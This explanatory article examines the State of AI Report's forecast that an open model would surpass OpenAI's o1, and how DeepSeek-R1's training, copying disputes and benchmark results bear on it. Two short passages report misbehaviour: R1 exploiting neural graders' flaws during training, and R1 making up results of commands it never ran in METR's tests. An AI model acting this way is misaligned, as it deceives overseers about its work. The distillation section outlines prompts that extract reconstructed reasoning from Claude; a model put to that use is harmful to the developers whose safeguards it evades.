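# The State of AI Report's 2024 forecast that an open model would beat OpenAI's o1 at reasoning

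## What was predicted, and how it was graded

The *State of AI Report* is a free survey of artificial intelligence that the investor Nathan Benaich has published as a slide deck every year since 2018. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which Benaich grades in the following edition. The seventh edition (Benaich and Chalmers, 2024) came out on 10 October 2024, a month after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its o1 model. The report's fifth prediction was that "an open source alternative to OpenAI o1 surpasses it across a range of reasoning ..."

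On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and that October Benaich graded the prediction a hit because of it. Whether the grade is fair depends on how one defines "open source", "surpasses" and even "o1".

Benaich is the founder and only general partner of Air Street Capital, a firm that invests in young AI companies. Alex Chalmers, who co-wrote the 2024 report, was the firm's platform lead. On one of the last slides, they declare conflicts of interest because they invest in or advise companies whose work they cite. They don't name the companies there, but refer readers to the firm's portfolio page.

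### o1 in the autumn of 2024

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Training stores what it learns in its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and modify it. OpenAI keeps o1's weights private and sells access over the internet, while Meta lets people download the weights of its Llama models. An "open source alternative" to o1 must at least have downloadable weights. People disagree about what else "open source" requires, and Benaich and Chalmers gave a slide in the same deck to that problem.

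A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers. A model's score is usually the share it gets right.

o1 stood out because it is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024), reported that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. OpenAI chose to hide the raw chain of thought from users and show them a summary.

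Customers could use only o1-preview, an early version, that day. OpenAI also published scores for the full o1, which it was still working to make as easy to use as its other models. VentureBeat (2024) reported that the full o1 reached ChatGPT subscribers on 5 December. On the same day, OpenAI launched a $200-a-month plan with what Metz (2024), in *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*, called "an expanded version of o1". OpenAI then released the full o1 to outside developers as the successor to o1-preview. The research group Epoch AI, on its page *o1*, dates the model to 17 December. DeepSeek later compared R1 with the version that has that date, o1-1217.

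In October 2024, the name "OpenAI o1" covered both a model that people could pay to use and a considerably stronger one that had been described publicly but not released.

### Two ways to score one exam

The confusion is already there in the 2024 deck. To convey how big a step o1 was, Benaich and Chalmers quoted results on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest for American high school students: a "whopping" 83.83 for o1 against 13.4 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary model of the time. The figure 83.83 is nowhere in OpenAI's announcement. The table there gives these percentages:

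| Model | Single attempt | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 56.7 |
| o1 (not yet released) | 74.4 | 83.3 |

The single-attempt score, pass@1, is the average share of questions that a model gets right in one try. Testers usually ask each question several times to make the estimate more reliable. With N questions, k tries at each and cᵢ correct tries on question i, the score is (1/N) × Σ(cᵢ/k). For the majority-vote score, cons@64, testers collect 64 answers to each question and grade only the most common one.

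If a model solves a problem in 40% of its tries and its wrong answers are spread over dozens of different numbers, the problem adds 0.4 to the single-attempt tally. In a vote of 64 tries, the right answer almost certainly wins, and the problem adds 1. Voting can also lower a score, because a model that gives the same wrong answer half the time will lose the vote and get nothing for that problem. On AIME, voting raised all three models' scores.

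The 13.4 on the slide is therefore a majority-vote score, and the 83.83 is almost certainly a mistake for 83.3, the full o1's majority-vote score, so the two are comparable. But 83.3 is a high standard for judging rivals, because o1 averaged 74.4 on the same exam in single attempts. o1 reached 93% when OpenAI sampled 1,000 answers and used a learned scoring function to choose among them. A rival that averaged 78 in single attempts would beat o1's single-attempt average but fall short of its majority-vote score.

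Straight after the scores, Benaich and Chalmers write that "this capability comes at a steep price", and they give the price of o1-preview: $15 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $60 per million output tokens. In October 2024, customers paying that price got o1-preview, which scored 56.7, rather than the model that scored 83.3 on the same measure.

### What the wording leaves open

On AIME, the choice between o1-preview and the full o1 changes the score to beat by 30 points in single attempts. People betting on nearly the same question had noticed the problem weeks before the deck came out. On Manifold, a site where users write questions and bet play money on them, a user had posted *Will an open source model beat OpenAI’s o1 model?* with a deadline of 31 March 2025. Under the small print, "o1" turned out to mean o1-preview. "Misleading title," one trader complained. Another, who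 had bet with the full model in mind, objected that this replaced one model with another rather than clarifying the question.

The traders also argued over which benchmarks should count. An early version of the rules required a win on any two well-known ones. A trader answered that this was "already true today" because Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model, scored higher on MGSM, a test of grade-school mathematics in several languages, and DROP, a test of reading comprehension. The question's author then restricted the rules to benchmarks on which o1-preview was ahead, and someone proposed requiring wins on two out of AIME, Codeforces, GPQA Diamond and MMMU.

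Benaich and Chalmers set no such limits on their own forecast. They asked for "a range of reasoning benchmarks", and two wins might or might not count as a range. The word "reasoning" rules out beating o1 at, for example, creative writing, where nobody thought it was especially good. Kahn (2024) dropped that word when reporting the forecast in *Fortune* five days later, in *OpenAI’s lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*, and wrote "a range of benchmarks".

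The State of AI Report set no margin by which an open model had to beat o1. OpenAI reported its AIME results out of 15 problems, so one problem is worth 6.7 percentage points, and a lead of a point or two is a small fraction of one problem. The report also didn't specify whether the developer or somebody else should run the tests, and it named no outside judge.

On a page about its accuracy, Benaich's State of AI Report team describes every prediction as checkable within about a year: "a named event, a threshold, a deadline." Prediction five doesn't fully fit that description. It names the model to beat and has a deadline of 10 October 2025, but it has no threshold.

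### How hard the call was

Benaich had some reason for optimism. In the launch letter, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report 2024* (2024), he wrote that the gap between open and proprietary models "appears to be no more", because Llama 3.1 405B could compete with the best models except o1. Open models had caught up once, and he predicted that within a year they would catch up again and surpass o1.

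Earlier catch-ups made that plausible but far from certain. An Epoch AI study, reported by TIME in November 2024, found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first GPT-4. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), summarizing Epoch's work, puts the lag at about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. A twelve-month lag would end in September 2025 if counted from o1-preview, just before the deadline, and in December 2025 if counted from the full o1, two months too late. These lags measure the time taken to match a model, but the forecast required beating it. As a rough guess from the averages, the forecast had about an even chance against o1-preview and a lower one against the full o1.

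Open models also had a large gap to close. Epoch AI found that before R1, o1 led Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 29 points on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

Forecasts from the time are of limited help in judging how easy the call was. Manifold also hosted a version of the o1 question, with a deadline of 30 September 2025, ten days before Benaich's. It accepted a win over either version of o1 on two recognised benchmarks. The market stood at 76% yes in September 2024, but that price came from only three traders and 80 units of play money.

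A question with more forecasters suggested the opposite. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model* (2024) opened three days before the deck appeared, and its 88 forecasters gave a final probability of 30% that a Chinese model would reach the top three of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between two chatbots' answers. R1 ranked third on 23 January 2025, which resolved the question as yes. But the question was about popularity with users rather than reasoning scores, and the model did not have to be open.

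RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) posted the question *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* on the forecasting site Metaculus. In late December 2024, a listing in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* showed a 15% chance for 1 January 2025. The answer for that date was later ruled to be yes, although DeepSeek released R1 nineteen days after it, and Metaculus annulled the 2026 part of the question. Since the forecast was at 15% only days before a date that was ruled a yes, forecasters were probably more unsure about how "frontier" and "open-source" would be interpreted than about the models.

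The evidence suggests the forecast was a real risk in October 2024. The surprise was how soon R1 appeared, 130 days after o1-preview and 46 days after the full o1 reached subscribers. Both gaps are shorter than the quickest catch-up in Epoch's range.

### The verdict and the record behind it

Benaich (2025) graded the 2024 list in *State of AI Report 2025*, published on 9 October 2025, a day before the twelve months were up. The public scorecard, on the State of AI Report page *AI predictions for 2027*, counts the o1 forecast as a hit and gives one line of evidence: "DeepSeek-R1 outperforms o1 on AIME, MATH-500, SWE-bench Verified." The first two benchmarks test competition mathematics, MATH-500 with a set of 500 problems, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in software. The line omits the scores, which version of o1 R1 outperformed, and who did the measuring.

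In *The Calls We Got Right*, a later State of AI Report page, Benaich's team worded the result more carefully, writing that R1 "reported results above" o1 on the same three benchmarks. This at least indicates that the numbers came from DeepSeek. The team also ranks the forecast as its best call by degree of difficulty and says it resolved "within three months". The actual time was slightly longer, at three months and ten days (102 days), from 10 October 2024 to R1's release on 20 January 2025, the date whose anniversary Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) marked.

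The team openly grades its own predictions. It publishes a short justification with each verdict so that readers can object, and it advises them to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion". The 2024 list had five hits, two partials and three misses, which Air Street Press (2025) gave as "5/10". *The Year AI Went Industrial*, an outside commentary on the 2025 edition, cautiously credits half the predictions with coming true "by the authors' own reckoning". Over all years, the 69 forecasts produced 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials.

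Benaich is generous in grading some predictions as hits. In 2023 he predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's top hits of 2024. He counted this as a hit because a song had already done so the year before and another had reached number 27 in Germany. He can also be strict, as in 2026, when he gave only a partial to a forecast that opposition to data centres would sway American elections, because the votes were not yet in.

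The team states on its accuracy page that it never edits the original wording of a prediction after publication, but that claim does not hold up. According to a note on its own scorecard, the 2024 deck "broadened" the wording of a 2023 forecast about a large AI company and an "inference-focused" chip firm (inference means running a finished model) to "acquires or builds". The change mattered because the forecast was graded a hit largely on the evidence that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were building their own chips. The o1 forecast, however, appears on the scorecard exactly as it was worded in the 2024 deck.

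The team's rules allow a grade of partial for a prediction that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition". A reader who concludes that R1 failed on openness, or on the range of benchmarks, could fairly argue for that grade. The change would lower the strict hit rate from 48% to 46%, and the figure with half credit would still round to 57%.

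## How DeepSeek-R1 was made, and how far it was independent of o1

Benaich and Chalmers predicted an "alternative" to o1, which ordinarily means a model that does the same job but comes from someone else. R1 does the same job because it is also a reasoning model. It is disputed whether R1 came entirely from someone else, because OpenAI suspects that DeepSeek trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models.

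Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, in 2023 with money from a hedge fund. Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek explained how they built R1 in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a peer-reviewed paper published in *Nature* in September 2025. Their longer paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), has most of the technical detail.

### R1-Zero

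R1 began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that could continue a text but had not been trained to answer questions. DeepSeek had trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, greatly reduces the computation needed to run such a large model.

DeepSeek first turned V3-Base into an experimental model called R1-Zero. Developers usually start by fine-tuning a base model, which means training it to imitate worked examples. Guo and colleagues skipped that step and used only reinforcement learning, because they suspected that imitating human solutions would keep the model from finding better ones. Each training step went like this:

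1. The researchers gave the model 32 questions with checkable answers, on subjects such as mathematics and programming. A fixed instruction told it to write its reasoning first and its answer second, with tags around each.
2. The model wrote 16 different answers to each question, 512 in all.
3. A program scored every answer by fixed rules. In mathematics it compared the final result with the known one, and in programming it ran the code on test cases. Correct answers earned a reward, and so did correct use of the tags. Nothing scored the reasoning itself.
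4. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compared the 16 answers with one another. It then adjusted the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on a number called the advantage. If the 16 answers earn rewards r₁ to r₁₆, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. (If all 16 use the tags properly, the format reward is the same for each and cancels out.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. A correct answer therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

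A correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If only one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from, so the model learns most from questions it solves some of the time.

GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model, and it penalizes the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself. Its main advantage is that it needs fewer computing resources than PPO, an older algorithm. PPO needs a second network, usually about as big as the model, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

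Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. With a majority vote of 16 answers, it reached 86.7%. The answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Guo and colleagues call a sudden rise in the use of "wait" an "aha moment". It came after about step 8,000. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, which they say caused a jump in both length and accuracy, so this change may also have contributed to the aha moment.

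The base model mattered a great deal. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the same approach failed in early trials on two much smaller models, which tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. It concludes that reinforcement learning draws out potential that a large base model already has. If so, tracing the source of R1's reasoning also requires examining V3-Base's training data.

### From R1-Zero to R1

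R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. To fix these problems, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages.

The researchers first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand worked examples to make its reasoning readable. They collected correct solutions from R1-Zero, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base, then rewrote more in that style. The fine-tuning made the model much better at following instructions, but it scored only 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero. The researchers attribute the low score to the small number of examples.

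A round of reinforcement learning recovered most of the lost performance. It used the same method as R1-Zero's training, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.

The third stage broadened the model's abilities. The researchers had it answer many reasoning questions several times each and kept about 600,000 correct, readable answers. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, some of them from V3's training set. Then they fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole collection.

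A final round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less likely to produce harmful answers. The researchers used neural networks to grade tasks such as essay writing, where quality can't be judged by a simple rule. They used these graders only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit the graders' flaws when it trained with them for longer.

The scores after each stage show what changed. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions, AlpacaEval 2.0 rates its answers to general questions, and the Codeforces rating measures skill in programming contests.

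| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1,444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After the first fine-tuning | 59.0 | 1,534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 1,687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After the second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 1,746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 2,029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1 scores less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, so reinforcement learning alone was enough for nearly all of R1's score in competition mathematics. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, R1 scores lower than R1-Zero, with 71.5% against 75.8%. The later training stages improved R1's programming a lot.

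DeepSeek estimates that this work cost $294,000, based on 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounts for $202,000 of that. The estimate excludes the base model, V3-Base, which cost roughly $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. V3-Base therefore makes up about 95% of the combined cost. Even that total is well below the tens of millions of dollars that rival models are thought to have cost.

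### The dispute over copying

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. It is a common and legitimate technique, as the American AI company Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). DeepSeek used it openly to make six smaller models from R1, but is accused of also using the output of American companies' models without permission.

Soon after R1's release, the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied part of it, telling *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported.

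However, the researchers acknowledge in *DeepSeek-R1* that some of the web pages used to train V3-Base contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". They write that V3-Base may have learned from these answers indirectly, but that they did not add any on purpose.

The researchers give V3-Base's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out. If that is right, the answers on those pages came from older OpenAI models such as GPT-4, not o1. OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it from o1's replies. DeepSeek could still have collected o1's final answers and reasoning summaries and used them in the later fine-tuning.

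As a control, the researchers also applied their reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. On AIME 2025, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

This is good evidence that the method can improve a model's reasoning without help from o1, but weaker evidence about R1 itself. Qwen2-Math-7B may have been trained on answers from GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work on a base model with no OpenAI text in its training data. The score of 22.3% is also far below R1-Zero's 77.9%, and the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from V3-Base's size and how much from its training data. It also doesn't test whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's output in fine-tuning.

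R1-Zero is stronger evidence on that last point. Fine-tuning is the most obvious way for a rival's reasoning to get into a model, and DeepSeek says it trained R1-Zero without any, yet R1-Zero almost equalled R1 in mathematics. Anyone can download R1-Zero to check its scores and try the training method themselves, though outsiders can't check how DeepSeek actually trained it. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by going through peer review.

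Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But other labs' attempts to replicate the work suggested to him that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

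### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI made more specific accusations in a memo to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs. OpenAI had detected new methods of getting round its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Just Security, a website on law and policy, adds that OpenAI described DeepSeek employees as systematically harvesting its models' output. However, the Bloomberg report describes the aim as training R1's successor.

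Eleven days later, Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek and said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers. Some of the prompts asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Such prompts can produce chain-of-thought training data even when a developer hides the model's original reasoning, so the method could in principle work on o1. But Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's campaign and didn't link it to R1. OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with DeepSeek, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

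In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a broader charge in a memo, accusing actors in China and elsewhere of distillation on an industrial scale. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported the memo. In written testimony to the House committee the same month, Yusuf Mahmood called R1 the product of the "first highly publicized distillation attack". As evidence, Mahmood cited DeepSeek's description of using "external data" to improve R1, which is far from an admission that the data came from OpenAI.

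The 2026 disclosures make it more believable that DeepSeek would use a rival's output, but they don't establish that it did so for R1. Most likely, DeepSeek developed R1's training method itself and applied it to a base model that had learned from some of OpenAI's older answers on the web. DeepSeek also had help that is harder to trace, because OpenAI's announcement of o1 had already shown that this kind of training works, which gave DeepSeek less reason to doubt the approach.

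R1 counts as an alternative to o1 even if it borrowed from OpenAI's work, because the forecast didn't require a model developed independently. The forecast also seemed to imply that open developers could catch up by their own efforts, and proof of large-scale copying would matter more for that claim.

### How quickly DeepSeek caught up

R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview and 46 days after the full o1. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best closed ones. It put the lag at four months for the first months of 2026. By these later standards, R1's delay after o1-preview was about normal, and its delay after the full o1 was unusually short.

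Comparing R1 with o1 slightly overstates how close DeepSeek was to OpenAI. OpenAI had announced o3, a stronger successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, although customers had to wait until April 2025 for the full model.

Other measurements give longer lags. The latest, listed on Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* and dated 16 October 2026, covers only cyber capabilities. It puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. The British government's AI institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months in the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

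*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The gap was smallest around the release of R1.

The forecast could have come true even if DeepSeek had been much slower. An open model that matched the full o1 seven months after its release would have arrived in early July 2025, three months before the deadline.

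## Did R1 surpass o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks?

R1 was about as good as the full o1 at reasoning but did not clearly surpass it. R1 had a few very small leads in DeepSeek's own figures, while o1 did better in most outside tests. R1 beat o1-preview by a wide margin in mathematics and programming. In May 2025, more than four months before the deadline, DeepSeek released an update, R1-0528, which outscored the full o1.

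### DeepSeek's own figures

DeepSeek tested R1 on 20 benchmarks but had scores for o1-1217 on only 10 of them. The scores below are percentages except the Codeforces ratings, which work like ratings in chess.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1-1217 | R1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Difficult contest mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 | +0.6 |
| MATH-500 | Contest mathematics, mostly easier than AIME | 97.3 | 96.4 | +0.9 |
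| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 49.2 | 48.9 | +0.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming contest problems | 65.9 | 63.4 | +2.5 |
| DROP | Questions about a passage, often with counting or arithmetic | 92.2 | 90.2 | +2.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 | −4.2 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | 2,029 | 2,061 | −32 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several programming languages | 53.3 | 61.7 | −8.4 |
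| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on general knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 | −1.0 |
| SimpleQA | Short questions about obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 | −16.9 |

Each model leads on five benchmarks. The abstract of the original January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* claimed only "performance comparable to OpenAI-o1-1217 on reasoning tasks". The paper later described R1 as "slightly surpassing" o1 on AIME, "on par" with it on MATH-500 and comparable on SWE-bench Verified. The State of AI Report's scorecard lists these three benchmarks and uses the word "outperforms" for all of them.

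The forecast was about reasoning, and some of these benchmarks measure something else. SimpleQA tests recall and MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so it is fair to ignore R1's defeats there. But R1's win on DROP is doubtful evidence of better reasoning, because DeepSeek's non-reasoning chat model, V3, scored 91.6 and also beat o1. SWE-bench Verified has a similar weakness, because Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.8, ahead of both R1 and o1, without o1's kind of long reasoning.

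Whether R1 comes out ahead depends on which benchmarks are counted. If SimpleQA, MMLU and DROP are excluded, R1 leads on four of the remaining seven. OpenAI opened its September 2024 announcement of o1 with results on Codeforces, AIME and GPQA Diamond, and R1 leads on only one of those. R1 would also fail a test proposed on Manifold, which required wins on two of AIME, Codeforces, GPQA Diamond and MMMU. MMMU questions include images, which R1 can't process.

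### How large the leads are

AIME 2024 consists of two exams with 15 problems each, so R1's lead of 0.6 points equals 0.18 of one problem. The lead can be a fraction of a problem because DeepSeek asked R1 every question 64 times and averaged the results. Over those 1,920 attempts, it amounts to about 12 extra correct answers.

Would R1 still lead if the examiners had set different problems of the same kind? A standard error gives a rough idea, since it measures how much a score would typically vary from one set of questions to another. For two models with scores p₁ and p₂ on n questions, the standard error of the difference is about

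√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

On AIME this is √(0.798 × 0.202/30 + 0.792 × 0.208/30) = 0.104, or about 10 points. The same calculation for all three benchmarks on the scorecard gives:

| Benchmark | R1's lead (points) | Lead in problems | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.6 | 0.18 of 30 | 10 |
| MATH-500 | 0.9 | 4.5 of 500 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.3 | 1.5 of 500 | 3.2 |

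Statisticians usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. All three leads are smaller than one.

However, the formula assumes that the two models' errors are independent. They probably aren't, because both models faced the same questions, and a problem that is hard for one is likely to be hard for the other. The true standard errors would then be smaller. If the correlation were as high as 0.9, for example, they would shrink by about two thirds, to 3.3 points on AIME, 0.35 on MATH-500 and 1.0 on SWE-bench Verified. R1's lead on MATH-500 would then be convincing, but its leads on AIME and SWE-bench Verified would still be too small to distinguish from chance.

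But the same correction that strengthens R1's win on MATH-500 would help o1 at least as much. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, o1's lead of 4.2 points is about one standard error if the errors are independent and three if their correlation is 0.9. The same change in correlation would raise o1's lead on the 225 exercises of Aider-Polyglot from just under two standard errors to almost six. The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* marks o1's score on GPQA Diamond as statistically significant at the 1% level.

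### Where o1's scores came from

*DeepSeek-R1* explains that o1-1217 was difficult to access from mainland China, so DeepSeek copied its scores from official reports instead of running the model. DeepSeek ran R1 with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer and a moderate amount of randomness, and OpenAI may have used different settings for o1.

Such choices can easily outweigh a lead of 0.6 points. In September 2024, OpenAI reported a score of 44.6 for o1-preview on AIME 2024. In December, it reported 42.0 for a model with the same name, a difference of 2.6 points. DeepSeek's AIME score for R1-Zero rose from 71.0 to 77.9 between the two versions of its paper, perhaps because of further training or a different set-up.

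Two of the copied scores also look wrong. DeepSeek lists o1-1217 at 47.0 on SimpleQA, whereas OpenAI reported 42.6, a possible error that favours o1. On LiveCodeBench, the possible error favours R1. The original version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the same score, 63.4, to both o1-1217 and the unreleased o1 of September 2024, though the two differ on every other benchmark for which DeepSeek lists both. R1's 2.5-point lead on LiveCodeBench, its largest on any of the ten benchmarks, may therefore be over an older o1.

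### Contamination

R1's training data may have included some of the test questions. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data, inflates a model's score because the model can recall an answer instead of working it out.

DeepSeek tried to keep test questions out of the training data by removing any text that shared a run of ten words with a test question or its solution. In mathematics alone, the filter removed about six million texts from the base model's training data. For the later stages of training, DeepSeek took mathematics problems only from competitions held before 2023 and applied the same filter.

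The filter can't catch reworded questions. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges this and warns that benchmarks from before 2024 may be contaminated. MATH-500 is the obvious worry, because its problems come from a collection published in 2021. It is also the only benchmark on the scorecard where R1's lead might be statistically significant. AIME 2024 is more recent, but the exam took place months before V3-Base's training data ends in July 2024, so the data could include web pages discussing its problems. Contamination doesn't necessarily favour R1, since OpenAI could have trained o1 on reworded versions of the same problems.

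### Newer exams and outside testers

The simplest way to avoid contamination is to test a model on an exam that didn't exist when it was trained. Students sat AIME 2025 in February 2025, a few weeks after R1's release. DeepSeek reports that R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems, compared with 12.0 for o1-1217. R1 scored slightly higher than o1 on AMC 12 2024, an easier contest from November 2024, with 143.7 points out of 150 against 141.0. A correct answer on that contest is worth six points, so R1's lead is less than half a question.

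American students qualify for the national olympiad on an index that adds the AMC score to ten times the AIME score. On this index, o1 scored 261.0 and R1 scored 256.7, both above the threshold of 251.5 that DeepSeek used. These results suggest that R1's skill in mathematics did not come only from memorization, but they give no sign that R1 was better than o1.

The best evidence comes from people who tested both models themselves, which avoids the problem of copied scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs seven benchmarks on each model and combines the results into an index, so the index covers a range of benchmarks, as the forecast required. Its *DeepSeek's R1 leaps over xAI, Meta and Anthropic* (2025) reports a score of 60 for the original R1 and 62 for o1, a small gap in o1's favour.

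o1 did much better than R1 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The organisers keep these test puzzles off the public web. OpenAI lets developers choose how long o1 thinks, so ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) has three results for it:

| Model | Score (%) | Average tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
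|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 15.8 | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low setting | 20.5 | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, medium setting | 31 | 13,000 | $0.79 |
| o1, high setting | 35 | 22,000 | $1.31 |

o1 was ahead even at the low setting, where it wrote only slightly more than R1. At the high setting, its score was more than double R1's, though it cost over 20 times as much. R1 was the better bargain, but the forecast was about scores and not about value for money.

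The research organisation METR tested R1 as an agent, having it carry out multi-step tasks by typing commands into a computer. In *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, R1 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take human experts about 35 minutes, slightly better than o1-preview. The figure for V3 was about 33 minutes, so DeepSeek's reasoning training had hardly helped with this kind of work.

METR also gave R1 six difficult AI research tasks. With 16 hours per task, R1 did roughly as well as o1 did in one hour. METR made only a moderate effort to improve R1's performance. R1 also sometimes made up the results of commands it had never run. The tasks require tool use as well as reasoning, so they are weaker evidence about the forecast than the Artificial Analysis index.

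On 24 January 2025, R1, o1 and a Google model tied for first place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, in a ranking that corrects for the style of the answers. But that ranking measures popularity with users rather than reasoning.

### Which version of o1 counts

R1's results look much better against the two versions of o1 that OpenAI had published scores for by the time of the forecast. The table's figures for o1-1217 come from DeepSeek's paper.

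| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 | 1,258 |
| Full o1, September 2024 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 | 1,673 |
| o1-1217 | 79.2 | 96.4 | 75.7 | 2,061 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 2,029 |

R1 beats o1-preview by 35 points on AIME (about three standard errors) and by 12 on MATH-500 (about seven). It also leads by 8 points on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI reported a score of 41.3 for o1-preview. On GPQA Diamond, o1-preview is 1.8 points ahead, but that gap could easily be chance. If "OpenAI o1" means o1-preview, then R1 surpassed it on a range of reasoning benchmarks. On that reading, R1 would even pass the Manifold test, with wins on AIME and Codeforces.

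The full o1 of September 2024 is harder to beat. R1 leads it by 5.4 points on AIME, or 1.6 problems, and by 2.5 points on MATH-500, which is about two standard errors. R1's Codeforces rating is also far higher, but ratings from different sources are hard to compare. OpenAI rated its September model at 1,673, while DeepSeek lists the same model at 1,843. R1 is 5.8 points behind the September model on GPQA Diamond.

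R1 also beat the majority-vote score of 83.3 on AIME that Benaich and Chalmers evidently meant to quote on their slide. With majority voting, R1 scored 86.7, a difference of one problem out of 30.

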